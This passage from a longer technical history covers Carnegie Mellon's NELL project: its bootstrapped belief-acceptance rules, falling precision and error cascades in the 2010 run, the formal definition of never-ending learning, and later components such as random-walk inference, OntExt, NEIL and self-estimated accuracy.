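These gains are large for categories, but some of them come from accepting fewer names, since a method that accepts fewer can keep to the easy ones. The uncoupled list method accepted an average of 976 names per category, the coupled one 271, and the combined method 199. Carlson therefore also compared pairs of methods at equal recall, the share of the true facts that a method finds. Coupling then made little difference to web lists, with 78% precision for categories against 76%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Requiring agreement still helped, with the combined method scoring 92% against 82% for coupled lists alone, and 91% against 85% for coupled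 text patterns alone.

Caution has some value in itself, because a bootstrap learner has no other way to detect when a category is complete. The world has only about 200 countries. The uncoupled list method collected 1,000 "countries", of which about 37% were right, while the combined method collected 207 with 93% precision.

Requiring agreement also had drawbacks. The combined method found nothing for 13 of the 27 relations, because often only one of the two methods could find many examples. It also did poorly on sports equipment, with a precision of 23%, compared with 57% for coupled web lists alone.

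### From candidate to belief

NELL used a looser version of the agreement rule. Its components proposed candidates, each with a probability and a note of the evidence. A program called the Knowledge Integrator accepted a candidate as a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if at least two components proposed it with lower probabilities.

For text patterns, the probability came from a simple formula,

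p = 1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of accepted patterns that had extracted the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give 0.9375. A candidate with no other support therefore needed four patterns. The formula for web lists was the same, with c as the number of page templates. One pattern and one template were enough together, although each gave a probability of only 0.5.

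Carlson and colleagues call the formula a heuristic. In effect, it treats every pattern as wrong half the time, independently of the others. But many patterns are near copies of each other. The list of emotion patterns in Mitchell and colleagues' talk includes "heart filled with", "heart was filled with", "heart is filled with" and "heart is full of". A name that occurs after all four would get 0.94, though the four together are little more evidence than one. Thrun's rule for combining votes about shoe pictures had the same weakness.

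The Integrator also enforced the coupling constraints. It rejected a candidate for a category if the name already belonged to an incompatible one, and it rejected a relation between two names unless both were at least candidates for the right categories. It could accept up to 250 new beliefs per category or relation in each iteration, but rarely reached that limit. The components then retrained on the enlarged knowledge base before the next iteration.

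Carlson and colleagues compare this loop to expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for learning when some of the data are hidden. EM alternates between an E step, which uses the current model to estimate the hidden values, and an M step, which retrains the model on those estimates. In NELL the hidden values are the truth or falsehood of every possible fact, so the Integrator's decisions correspond to the E step and the retraining to the M step.

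Full EM was infeasible. Mitchell and colleagues estimated that it would have required labelling 20 million noun phrases and about 10¹⁴ pairs of them in every round. NELL instead considered only a small set of likely facts, which grew with each iteration. It also treated each accepted fact as true, whereas EM would have kept a probability for each.

A more important difference is that EM re-estimates every hidden value in each round, so it can correct an earlier guess, whereas this version of NELL never removed a belief. A wrong belief stayed in the training data and could block a correct one. If NELL had accepted a river's name as a city, and the two categories were mutually exclusive, it could not later add the name to the river category.

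### What the first run produced

In 67 days NELL completed 66 iterations and accepted 242,453 beliefs. About 95% concerned categories (e.g. the Buff-throated Warbler is a bird), and the rest concerned relations (e.g. Nirvana plays grunge). NELL accepted almost 10,000 beliefs in the first iteration and a few thousand in each later one.

To estimate precision, several judges checked 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run. They were fairly generous, and counted a fact as correct if it had once been true. They accepted "green leafy salad" as a vegetable but rejected "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group. In the table, the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

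| Iterations | New beliefs | Precision | Right, approx. | Wrong, approx. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 79,700 | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 55,300 | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 43,400 | 32,700 |

The overall precision, weighted by the number of beliefs, is 74%, which is the figure given in the paper's abstract. Each estimate comes from a sample of 100 and could be wrong by up to about 10 percentage points, but the fall from 90% to 57% is much too large to be chance.

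NELL did the first of its daily jobs, adding facts throughout the run. The evidence on the second is mixed. The pattern learner used the same two billion sentences in every iteration, so NELL got more out of the same text whenever it found beliefs there that earlier iterations had missed. But the new beliefs were less and less accurate, and nobody tested the later version against the earlier one on the same passages. Carlson and colleagues write that NELL "maintained high precision for many iterations" and that the decline was slow. That description is generous, because NELL was meant to run forever and more than four in ten of its new beliefs were wrong after two months.

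The average also hides very large differences. Carlson and colleagues picked seven categories and seven relations at random and judged 25 beliefs from each third of the run, or all of them where there were fewer. Half of those are in this table:

| Category or relation | 1–22 | 23–44 | 45–66 | New beliefs, 45–66 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| recordLabel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 748 |
| city | 92% | 80% | 96% | 1,002 |
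| magazine | 96% | 68% | 80% | 664 |
| cardGame | 40% | 20% | 0% | 2,472 |
| athletePlaysForTeam | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39 |
| teamWonTrophy | 88% | 72% | 44% | 174 |
| productType | 28% | 44% | 20% | 195 |

The web is full of spam advertising online casinos, which led NELL to collect strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games. NELL also made errors in the relation that should link a product to the kind of thing it is, such as pairing Microsoft Office with "PC". Type checking could do little to prevent these errors because the list of categories allowed any item as the product type.

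The cardGame category also shows how a few bad categories can sharply lower overall precision. It produced more than four times as many beliefs in the last third of the run as in the first, and every one the judges sampled from that last third was wrong. Weighted by output, the seven sampled categories had a combined precision of about 58% in that period, compared with 94% without cardGame. Seven categories are a small sample, but a later audit found the same pattern on a larger scale. After 100 iterations, a member of the group reviewed the whole knowledge base, either marking individual beliefs as wrong or discarding everything a category had accepted after it went wrong. Of 320,892 category beliefs, the reviewer marked 5,762 individually and discarded 76,146 in bulk. The reviewer rejected a much smaller share of the relation beliefs, 703 of 24,132 by the two methods combined.

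### Persistent cookies

The designers had tried to prevent such failures by choosing components that make different kinds of mistakes. If two components are each wrong about 10% of candidates, and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about only 1%. Carlson and colleagues think the results generally support this principle, because several components supported about 57% of the beliefs, by their counts. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't report whether those beliefs were more accurate than the others.

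They also describe a case in which the principle failed, in the category of baked goods:

1. The knowledge base correctly listed "cookies" as a baked good.
2. Many web pages mention whether cookies "are enabled in" a browser, so the pattern learner adopted "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods.
3. The pattern extracted "persistent cookies", which are small files that a website leaves on a computer. A single pattern gives a probability of 0.5, too low for acceptance without other support.
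4. The morphological classifier had learned from the same category that names ending in "cookies" are probably baked goods, so it gave the candidate a high probability.
5. The Knowledge Integrator now had two sources and accepted "persistent cookies" as a belief.

One component used the surrounding words and the other used the name, but both had trained on the same ambiguous word, which misled them in the same way. If one was wrong about a name ending in "cookies", the other was very likely wrong too, so the 1% calculation no longer applies. Mutual exclusion didn't help either, because it can reject a name only if the name already belongs to an incompatible category, and the list had no category for browser files.

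Because NELL's beliefs were permanent, the errors spread. According to Carlson's error log, "tracking cookies", "cookie information" and "encryption technology" entered the category in iteration 23, and many more technical terms followed. The classifier also gave heavy weight to the word "cookie", so it accepted "who stole cookie monsters cookies".

Other categories failed in similar ways. The classifier learned that "sauce" at the start of a name indicates a condiment, and the pattern learner, which often cut phrases in the wrong place, supplied "sauce teaspoon". The category for ethnic groups came to include languages because languages had no category of their own. Human checking missed a rule from the 40th iteration that put every team that plays football in the NFL, including Brazil's.

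Carlson concluded from the log that every category needs a related category to supply near misses as negative examples, as a category for languages would have done for ethnic groups. He also concluded that the Integrator should rely less on high confidence from a single component, because each of the four had caused errors in at least one category or relation, on its own or with others. Because the errors were so regular, he thought a few well-timed human corrections might have prevented many of them.

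### Why precision fell

Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline in precision. First, NELL found the easy facts early. Once it had the famous cities, it had to find obscure ones, and staying as precise on harder cases takes better extractors. Second, NELL's mistakes led it to learn further mistakes.

They don't measure how much each reason contributed, but their figures give some indication. If the main problem were that the easy facts had run out, we would expect most categories to slow down and become somewhat less accurate. Cities did slow down, from 4,311 new beliefs in the first third to 1,002 in the last, but their precision ended slightly higher than it began. The categories whose precision collapsed often sped up, as cardGame did, which we would expect from a program that trains on its own errors. In the audit, most of the rejected beliefs also came from categories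 that had gone wrong as a whole. So training on its own errors probably accounts for most of the decline, though a proper test would have corrected the errors partway through one run and compared it with an uncorrected run.

NELL needed better extractors for the harder facts, and it needed a person or program to remove errors that led to further errors. The original plan allowed for 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, but during the 67 days people only approved rules. Carlson and colleagues suggested that NELL could select its least certain items for people to check. Rejecting the pattern "X are enabled in" would take a person only a few seconds and would prevent more errors than rejecting its results one at a time. In his thesis, Carlson predicted that with 15 minutes of help a day, NELL could learn millions of facts "at very high precision".

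### Reception in October 2010

*The New York Times* published an article about NELL on 5 October 2010, when the knowledge base held about 440,000 beliefs, and other outlets followed. The university's feature on NELL reported that the program was "continually improving accuracy and efficiency", but also that the cookies mistake had set off a "domino effect".

The linguist Dennis Baron was more sceptical. In *It's alive! New computer learns language like a human, almost* (2010), he gave NELL a C for its 74% and made fun of its mistakes. NELL had classified "security risk" as a board game with 91.4% confidence because Risk is one, and had tentatively listed the First Amendment as a musical instrument. Baron wrote that a system in which beliefs are never withdrawn "sounds more like religion than science".

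The grade was out of date, because the 74% described the knowledge base in March. By October the group had been correcting errors for several months, and the project's web page, which History of Information quotes, put precision at about 87% in July. Baron also called NELL a rumour mill because it accepted facts from several less reliable sources. Those sources were NELL's own components, not websites. The objection still has some force, because the formula for text patterns scores a statement higher when it appears in many different phrasings, so a popular myth could pass as easily as a fact.

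His point about permanent beliefs was stronger, since it identified the feature that had let the cookies error spread. He also doubted that NELL learned language the way people do. Children learn mostly by listening and talking, and they find "What has four wheels and flies?" easy and funny, while a program that collects names and relations can't parse the question.

Evans gave a friendlier account in *A computer learns the hard way*, an interview with Mitchell and Settles. NELL had become less accurate as it learned during its first 67 days, but Evans told readers that it would become more accurate the more it learned. Settles said that people joked about what NELL would pick up from internet forums, but that it largely ignored such text because the writing was too inconsistent. Mitchell promised to keep the knowledge base free for anyone to use and said that the group had "absolutely no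 intention" of stopping the program. He added that NELL would need further research to keep learning anything useful.

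## How NELL was extended and never-ending learning defined, 2010–2018

Mitchell's group kept running and changing NELL for the next eight years. They added new sources of evidence, made it possible to remove beliefs, and let NELL propose new relations. They also published a formal definition of never-ending learning at the AAAI conference in January 2015, with NELL as the case study. An extended version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018.

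### Tasks and constraints

In words, a never-ending learner acquires many types of knowledge over years of varied and mostly self-supervised experience. It uses what it has learned to learn more, and it monitors itself well enough to avoid getting stuck on a plateau. The formal version describes the problem such a learner faces, which is a pair:

ℒ = (L, C)

L is a set of learning tasks and C is a set of coupling constraints on their solutions. Each learning task is a triple, Lᵢ = ⟨Tᵢ, Pᵢ, Eᵢ⟩:

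- Tᵢ is the performance task, a pair ⟨Xᵢ, Yᵢ⟩ of possible inputs and outputs. For NELL, X might be all noun phrases and Y the answers "food" and "not food".
- Pᵢ is the performance measure, which gives every function from Xᵢ to Yᵢ a number, such as its accuracy. The function with the highest number, f*ᵢ = argmax Pᵢ(f), is the one to aim for.
- Eᵢ is the type of experience the agent learns from.

Each constraint is a pair ⟨φₖ, Vₖ⟩, where Vₖ lists the tasks the constraint connects and φₖ measures how well the solutions to those tasks satisfy it. The agent keeps producing new solutions to all its tasks, and over time these should score better on the performance measures and satisfy the constraints more fully.

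Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must learn two functions. The first, f₁: S → A, gives the action to take in each state, and the robot learns it while a person steers by remote control. The second, f₂: S × A → S, predicts the state that will follow an action, and the robot learns it by wandering on its own. The constraint is that f₁ must give the actions that lead to the goal fastest according to f₂.

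Suppose the robot has to reach its charger from any of ten places in a building. In nine of them, f₁ selects the move that f₂ predicts to be quickest, so we might set φ = 0.9. In the tenth, f₁ selects a right turn, but f₂ predicts that a right turn leads to a dead end and a left turn to the charger. At least one function is wrong there. If the robot has often wandered through that part of the building, and the person never steered it there, f₁ is more likely to be wrong, and the robot can correct it without another demonstration. If the person often steered it there and the robot has hardly explored the area on its own, f₂ is the one to correct.

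Xavier's frozen action models couldn't improve in this way, but under Mitchell's constraint each function can help to correct the other.

The formal part of the definition sets no minimum number of tasks, no rate of improvement and no length of time, so two spam filters that have to agree would satisfy it. The stricter requirements are four properties stated only in words. The tasks should be many and varied, the experience diverse and mostly self-supervised, and the learning staged, so that solving one task helps with the next. The learner should also be able to reflect on its own performance and add new representations, tasks and constraints. Programs can have these properties to different degrees, so the definition is better for describing a system than for deciding whether it qualifies.

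The robot can check whether f₁ and f₂ agree, but it may have no way to check whether either is right. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this, and say a key open question is under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct.

### NELL as a never-ending learning problem

By November 2014, NELL had over 2,500 learning tasks and more than a million constraints. The table compares the 2014 system with the first version and with the figures in the 2018 article.

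| | March 2010 | November 2014 | 2018 article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categories | 123 | 280 | 293 |
| Relations | 55 | 327 | 461 |
| Functions to learn | 531 | over 2,500 | over 4,100 |
| Web pages in the text corpus | 500 million | 500 million | 1.23 billion |

In 2014 each category had up to five classifiers, which used a name's spelling, the sentences around it, the code of web pages that list it, live web searches, and pictures. Each relation had three classifiers and its own set of inference rules.

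Unlike the first version, the knowledge base kept names separate from the things they refer to. "Bank" could refer to a company or a landscape feature, and "NYC" and "Big Apple" could refer to the same city. NELL used another two classifiers per category to find synonyms. One compared the spelling of two names, and the other compared the beliefs stored about them.

The components could now also propose deleting a belief, and the Knowledge Integrator reassessed its confidence in beliefs at each iteration. NELL could therefore correct an error such as "persistent cookies", which removes Baron's strongest objection to the 2010 version.

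The constraints were of five kinds:

1. Classifiers that use different evidence for the same category have to agree. If the spelling of "Pittsburgh" suggests a city, the sentences around it should too.
2. A member of a category also belongs to the parent category. Every beverage is a food.
3. Nothing belongs to two categories that exclude each other. A beverage can't be an emotion.
4. The two sides of a relation have to be the right kinds of thing. In zooInCity(x, y), x must be a zoo and y a city.
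5. Beliefs have to fit the inference rules that NELL has learned. If an athlete plays for a team and the team plays hockey, the athlete probably plays hockey.

Mutual exclusion probably accounts for a large share of the million. The 280 categories form 39,060 pairs. If each category has five classifiers, each pair of categories gives 25 pairs of classifiers that could contradict each other, for a total of 976,500, although not every pair of categories is exclusive.

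People specified the parent categories, exclusions and argument types whenever they added a category or relation. NELL learned the inference rules itself, and had tens of thousands of them by 2014. Mitchell stressed in a 2017 talk that each learned rule is also a new coupling constraint. For example, if NELL has read that Mats Sundin plays for the Toronto Maple Leafs and that the Maple Leafs play hockey, it infers that Sundin plays hockey. Every sentence that mentions both Sundin and hockey can then help train the pattern learner.

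Errors can spread the same way. The rule that put every football team in the NFL would have turned sentences about Brazil into training data for American football. A learned rule is also not independent evidence for the beliefs it supports, because it comes from the same knowledge base as they do.

### Inference by random walks

The original Rule Learner could handle only relations with a single right answer, such as an athlete's league, and its rules applied to few cases. Lao, Mitchell and Cohen (2011) proposed the Path Ranking Algorithm (PRA) as a replacement in *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base*. PRA treats the knowledge base as a graph, with a node for each thing and a labelled arrow for each relation between two things.

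A path, in this method, is a sequence of relations. To find Hines Ward's league, one useful path is "plays for team", then "team plays in league". The algorithm imagines a walker who starts at Hines Ward and follows that sequence, choosing at random wherever several arrows have the right label. The probability of ending at node e is

h(e) = Σ h′(e′) / n(e′)

where h′(e′) is the probability of being at e′ one step earlier, n(e′) is the number of arrows with the required label that leave e′, and the sum runs over the nodes with such an arrow to e.

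With three entities, the calculation is short:

1. The walker starts at Hines Ward with probability 1.
2. One "plays for team" arrow leaves Hines Ward, and it leads to the Steelers, so the walker gets there with probability 1/1 = 1.
3. One "plays in league" arrow leaves the Steelers, and it leads to the NFL, so the walker ends there with probability 1/1 = 1.

For Eli Manning, the same path leads to the Giants, the name of both a football team in New York and a baseball team in San Francisco. Two arrows leave that node, so the walker ends at the NFL or Major League Baseball with probability 0.5 each. A rule with a fixed confidence would have assigned the same confidence to its conclusions about Ward and Manning.

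The probability for each path then becomes a feature in a logistic regression, which learns how much weight each path deserves. Mitchell worked through an example in his 2014 talk, where the question is which country Pittsburgh is in. One path goes from Pittsburgh to Pennsylvania, back to a random city in Pennsylvania, and on to that city's country. It ends at the U.S. with probability 0.8 and has a weight of 0.32. Another goes from Pittsburgh to a company located there, such as Delta or PPG, then to another of the company's locations and that location's country. It sometimes ends in Japan, because one of the locations is Tokyo, but it reaches the U.S. with probability 0.6 and has a weight of 0.20. Together they give

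0.8 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.376

and the logistic function turns this into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.376)), or 0.59. Mitchell's figure, which includes further paths, is 0.58.

Neither path would make a good rule by itself. The path with the highest weight in Mitchell's list for this relation goes from a city to its river, to another city on the same river, and then to that city's country. This works for most rivers but not for the Danube. PRA can use such evidence because it adds up many weak clues.

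The average number of possible paths per question rose from 15,376 with up to three steps to 1.9 million with four. To reduce this number, Lao and colleagues kept only paths that could be followed in at least 1% of the training cases and that reached at least one right answer. This left 136 of the paths with up to three steps. The regression then gave more than half of those a weight of zero, leaving 63.

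They tested PRA on NELL's knowledge base after 165 iterations, when it held about half a million high-confidence beliefs. Mechanical Turk workers judged new facts for the eight relations where the Rule Learner had found high-confidence rules. The table shows the average share of correct facts among each method's highest-ranked answers.

| Answers counted | PRA | Rule Learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
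| Top 10 | 79% | 76% |
| Top 100 | 67% | 38% |
| Top 1,000 | 62% | 7% |

The difference is statistically significant for the top 100 but not for the top 10. The Rule Learner's low figures are misleading because Lao and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong. For teams' home stadiums, the Rule Learner found only two answers, both right, and so scored 2% in the top 100, while PRA scored 48%. The lower rows therefore mostly measure how many correct facts a method can supply, and PRA supplied far more. PRA also worked on relations with several right answers, where the Rule Learner couldn't run, and scored 62% in the top 100 for eight of them.

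About a third of PRA's top 100 answers were wrong, though. Inferences this inaccurate are useful as one source among several, but accepting them on their own is dangerous because NELL trains on its beliefs. The exact figures are also uncertain, since one of the researchers checked 100 of the workers' verdicts and found that only 74 were right.

### OntExt and new relations

At first, NELL could learn only about the categories and relations that people had put in its ontology. Mohamed, Hruschka and Mitchell (2011), in *Discovering Relations between Noun Categories*, described OntExt, a program that proposes new relations. It processes every pair of categories, such as drugs and diseases, in three steps.

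1. It collects sentences that mention a known member of each category, such as "Prozac may cause migraines". It discards rare phrases and phrases that involve too few different names.
2. It groups the connecting phrases by the pairs of names they share. If "can cure" and "is a treatment for" both occur between Vioxx and arthritis, and between many other pairs, they probably mean the same thing. "Can cause", "may cause" and "can lead to" form a different group. Each group is a candidate relation, and the pairs most typical of it become the seed examples.
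3. A trained classifier removes candidates that don't look like real relations, and a person checks the rest.

The grouping doesn't depend on shared words, so "in heart of" and "which flows through" can both indicate that a river runs through a city.

OntExt produced 781 candidate relations from 122 categories. Mohamed and colleagues checked 252 of them by hand and found 115 valid. Some failures came from mistakes already in the knowledge base. NELL had listed pigs and rabbits as condiments, so OntExt proposed a relation for condiments wearing clothes. Other failures came from ambiguous names. "Time" and "People" are also magazine titles, so OntExt used sentences about baking cookies to propose that baked goods bake magazines. Some candidates were incomplete, such as a newspaper "is reporting that" a company, and others had no clear meaning, such as an emotion "of living in" a state.

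The classifier used features such as how common and how ambiguous the names were. In tests on the 252 labelled candidates, 72% of those it accepted were valid, and it found 72% of the valid ones. It would therefore have accepted about 116 candidates, 33 of them invalid, so a person still had to check.

By 2014 OntExt had added 62 relations, including animalEatsFood, clothingGoesWithClothing and athleteInjuredBodyPart. Each created four new learning tasks: three classifiers to find examples in text and on web pages, and a set of inference rules. This is the clearest case of NELL extending its own learning problem, as the definition requires. But the ontology grew by 272 relations between 2010 and 2014, so people presumably added the other 210. The 2018 article still gives OntExt's total as 62, although the ontology had gained another 134 relations. Either nobody updated the figure, or OntExt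 added none of them.

Settles also found a way to look for subcategories without new software. He added a relation for "is a kind of animal" and let NELL learn it like any other. NELL used phrases such as "and other nocturnal animals" to find subcategories such as pets and predators, and it listed humans as predators.

### Live searches and pictures

The pattern learner could use only sentences already in its corpus. In *OpenEval*, Samadi, Veloso and Blum (2013) described a component that could look for evidence about a particular statement, for example that gastrointestinal bleeding is a side effect of aspirin. *Evaluating Correctness of Propositions Using the Web*, by the same three researchers, explains that OpenEval turns the statement into a search query and extracts features from the pages returned. A classifier then decides whether they support the statement. The classifier learns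 from a few seed examples, and those for one relation serve as negative examples for the others. OpenEval's answers become more accurate when it has more time.

NELL's pictures came from the Never Ending Image Learner (NEIL), a separate program at Carnegie Mellon that Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta designed on principles similar to NELL's (*NEIL*, 2013). NEIL downloads pictures for a word such as "car" from Google Image Search and groups similar ones, which separates different meanings of the word and removes irrelevant pictures. It trains a detector on each group and runs the detectors over millions of images to find which things occur together. If it keeps finding wheels inside cars, and cars on racetracks, it records "wheel is a part of car" and "car is found in raceway". It then labels more pictures, preferring those that fit these relationships, and retrains the detectors.

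By 10 October 2013 NEIL had run for two and a half months on 200 processor cores. It had 1,152 categories of object, 1,034 of scene and 87 attributes, and had labelled more than 400,000 instances and found 1,703 relationships. Chen and colleagues checked random samples of 500 labels and 500 relationships from the sixth iteration and found 98% of the labels and 79% of the relationships correct. Accuracy for relationships had fallen from above 96% in the first iteration, but had levelled off by the third. NEIL had completed 16 iterations by October, so the check provides little evidence of its accuracy in the last ten. A follow-up paper, *Enriching Visual Knowledge Bases via Object Discovery and Segmentation* (Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2014), reports that by April 2014 NEIL had also traced the outlines of objects about 500,000 times.

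NEIL is also a test of coupling outside text. On 600 photographs of 12 kinds of scene, bootstrapping without relationships scored 0.54 in mean average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones. Using relationships during training raised the score to 0.57, and using them again to classify the test pictures raised it to 0.62. For 15 kinds of object, the corresponding scores were 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The gains are moderate and the test sets small, but the results support the idea that constraints between tasks help a program that labels its own data.

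To classify a noun phrase, NELL could now submit it to an image search and run NEIL on the resulting pictures. This did not help with categories such as musical genres, which have no typical appearance. NEIL also took new words from NELL. The exchange was probably still new in late 2014, since Mitchell listed vision among the project's "new directions" in a talk that October.

### What people still decided

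Mitchell and colleagues are open about how much of NELL people had designed or scheduled.

| Part of the system | What NELL learned | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | phrases, page templates, spelling features, synonyms | the kinds of evidence to use; the procedure for finding noun phrases |
| Constraints | inference rules | parent categories, exclusions, argument types |
| Ontology | candidate relations | the initial ontology, its seed examples, approval of new relations |
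| Order of learning | nothing | each new type of task and when to introduce it |

NELL's procedure for finding noun phrases is fixed, which can limit the rest of the system. Classifiers can learn to reject a wrongly split name such as "sauce teaspoon", but they can't recover the right one if the procedure never extracts it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend making as much of a never-ending learner as possible open to learning, a property they call "pervasive plasticity". Otherwise, the system may stop improving until a person rewrites the fixed part.

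NELL's way of representing knowledge was fixed too. It couldn't reason about time or space, so it couldn't properly represent that an athlete had moved from one team to another.

People also designed the curriculum. Mitchell and colleagues write that NELL only classified names and pairs of names for its first six months, and that they added rule learning and the discovery of relations once the knowledge base was large enough. This doesn't quite match their 2010 paper, in which the Rule Learner was already running during the first 67 days. In a 2014 talk, Mitchell laid out 12 stages. The early ones were classification, rules, synonyms, new relations and random walks. The later ones included understanding single sentences, working out when a belief was true, holding conversations on Twitter and, finally, having a robot body.

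The order makes sense because OntExt needs known drugs and diseases before it can look for relations between them, and PRA needs a graph to walk through. But the researchers judged when NELL was ready for the next stage, just as Ring had chosen the order of CHILD's mazes. Mitchell and colleagues regarded how a learner could arrange its own curriculum as another open question.

By its designers' standard, NELL clearly had the first two of the four properties, since it learned many tasks and labelled most of its data itself. It also learned in stages, but people arranged them. It was weakest at self-reflection. For example, it kept searching for new countries long after it had found nearly all of them.

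### What the 2018 article added

The 2018 article keeps the definition almost unchanged. It makes clear that NELL treated most constraints as soft, so a set of beliefs could violate one and incur a penalty. This matters for cases like the Giants, where a strict rule would force a choice that the evidence doesn't justify.

The main new component, Learned Embeddings, represents each noun phrase and category as a vector, a list of numbers, and each relation as a matrix. A neural network adjusts these numbers so that NELL's confident beliefs score higher than altered versions of them, such as a noun phrase paired with the wrong category. When the component assigned new noun phrases to the 293 categories, its first choice was right 88% of the time. It did less well on relations, perhaps because it had fewer examples. It also started from word vectors that other researchers had trained, so some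 of its knowledge came from outside NELL.

The article also describes VerbKB, a much larger source of new relations than OntExt. It grouped verbs by meaning and by the categories they connect. "Have", "suffer" and "survive", for example, can all link a person to a disease. VerbKB contained 86,000 proposed relations, far more than NELL's hardware and software could handle. The group considered asking NELL's Twitter followers which were worth learning, which would have kept people in charge of the choice. VerbKB was not yet in routine use.

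The last addition concerns the gap between consistency and correctness. Emmanouil Platanios, Avrim Blum and Mitchell had shown in 2014 that a learner can sometimes calculate how accurate its classifiers are without any labelled data. Suppose two classifiers answer the same yes/no question, have error rates e₁ and e₂, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

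a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

A third classifier adds two more equations of this form and one more unknown. The program can measure how often each pair agrees on unlabelled text, then solve the three equations for the three error rates. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, and each classifier does better than chance, the error rates must be 10%, 20% and 30%.

This depends on the errors being independent. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time, but two of them make exactly the same mistakes. Those two always agree, and each agrees with the third 68% of the time. The equations then give the identical pair an error rate of zero and the third classifier 32%. In the cookies case, two of NELL's components had shared a mistake in this way, so a simple version of the method would have made them look more reliable than they were.

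Platanios, Blum and Mitchell therefore replaced strict independence with the weaker assumption that errors are more likely to be nearly independent than strongly dependent. On 15 of NELL's categories, their accuracy estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average. In 2015 Mitchell and colleagues expected that NELL would soon estimate its own accuracy this way. By 2018 they had tested the algorithms, but NELL still had no component that used the estimates to decide what to work on.

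## What NELL's years of running showed

NELL could not yet evaluate its own performance, so Mitchell's group counted the beliefs in its knowledge base and tested whether later versions of the program were better at reading text than earlier ones.

Mitchell and colleagues report that by November 2014 NELL had completed 886 iterations and had about 89 million beliefs. This total is not directly comparable with the 242,453 beliefs of March 2010, because the meaning of "belief" had changed. In 2010 a belief was a candidate that the Knowledge Integrator had accepted as true, while the 89 million include weakly supported statements that would then have counted only as candidates. Only 2 million had high confidence, meaning that one component gave the statement a score of at least 0.9 or that several had proposed it independently. The 2010 rule for acceptance was nearly the same, so the number of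 beliefs meeting roughly that standard had grown about eightfold.

The 2018 article has figures for July 2017:

| | March 2010 | November 2014 | July 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterations completed | 66 | 886 | 1,064 |
| All stored beliefs | not comparable | 89 million | 117 million |
| High-confidence beliefs | 242,453 | 2 million | 3.81 million |

The same article rounds the total to 120 million elsewhere. In 2014 the number of high-confidence beliefs was growing more slowly than the total, and its growth had recently slowed. That growth then picked up, and over the next 32 months the number of high-confidence beliefs nearly doubled while the total rose by less than a third. The group added relations to the ontology in this period and more than doubled the text corpus in 2017, which may explain some of the increase.

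Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017) is Mitchell's final report on a research contract that began in October 2012. It gives a larger increase, from about 350,000 high-confidence beliefs at the start of the contract to 3,967,568 at the end. The starting figure is odd because NELL already had about 440,000 accepted beliefs in October 2010. Either the group had deleted many of them or it was counting differently.

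High confidence was also a looser standard than it sounds. Hugging Face's *Never Ending Language Learning (NELL)*, which describes a late public release of the data, warns that NELL's scores aren't probabilities. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten such beliefs are right.

One entry in that release shows how long NELL could take to accept a belief. In February 2011 the component that reads web lists proposed Aspect Medical Systems as a biotechnology company. The other evidence dates from March 2018, when the pattern learner found the name after phrases such as "research support from" and "educational grant from". NELL then had two sources and accepted the belief, with a score of 0.92. The new evidence was not very specific to biotechnology companies, since charities and government agencies also give research support.

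### Running out of countries

The "country" category shows why growth slows. NELL found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred iterations. After that, nearly everything it could add was a mistake or another name for a country it already had. In 2014 it was still searching for countries, though it had learned no useful new one for a year.

The same thing happened in small categories generally. NELL kept searching for planets after it had found the real ones, and proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". Larger categories didn't run out of members, but the remaining ones were harder. For emotions, NELL started with common words such as "gladness" and "loneliness" and later proposed "incredible lightness", "cavilingness" and "nonopprobriousness".

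NELL also slowed down. It completed about one iteration a day in its first 67 days, but iterations took more than five days on average between November 2014 and July 2017.

### Did NELL learn to read better?

In November 2014 Mitchell and colleagues carried out the test that was missing in 2010, and ran early and late versions of NELL on the same text. NELL's state depends entirely on its knowledge base, so they could recreate an old version by retraining the components on an old copy. The test had four steps:

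1. They took copies of the knowledge base from ten iterations between the 166th and the 886th, and retrained NELL on each.
2. Each version searched the same text for members of 18 categories and examples of 13 relations. The text was the corpus of 500 million pages plus the web as it stood on 14 November 2014.
3. For each of these 31 predicates (categories or relations), each version listed its 1,000 most confident predictions. The researchers left out any that people had already given NELL input on.
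4. They judged the top ten on each list, 20 chosen at random from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000. Different versions often made the same prediction, so this came to about 350 statements per predicate, or 11,000 in all.

Precision in the top ten rose gradually, with one early exception, and reached 85% in the latest version. With 310 predictions per version, that figure could be off by about four percentage points, or more if we allow for differences between predicates.

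Mitchell and colleagues also calculated mean average precision, which covers the whole list of 1,000 predictions and depends on their order. The usual method averages the precision at the position of each correct prediction. A list of four predictions, two of them correct, scores (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1 if the correct ones come first and (1/3 + 2/4) / 2, or about 0.42, if they come last. Carnegie Mellon University reports that this measure rose from 0.30 "initially" to 0.55 in 2017. Some of the gain may have come from better ranking. The 2018 article extends the test to twelve versions, the last from November 2016, and reports the same upward trend.

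Precision fell throughout NELL's first 67 days, and Carlson and colleagues estimated it at 74% overall. This seems to contradict the 2014 results, but the two tests measured different things. In 2010 the judges looked only at what NELL had added in each period, and by the last period it had already found the easy facts. In 2014 every version searched from the beginning, so all of them could get credit for easy facts, such as those about famous rivers.

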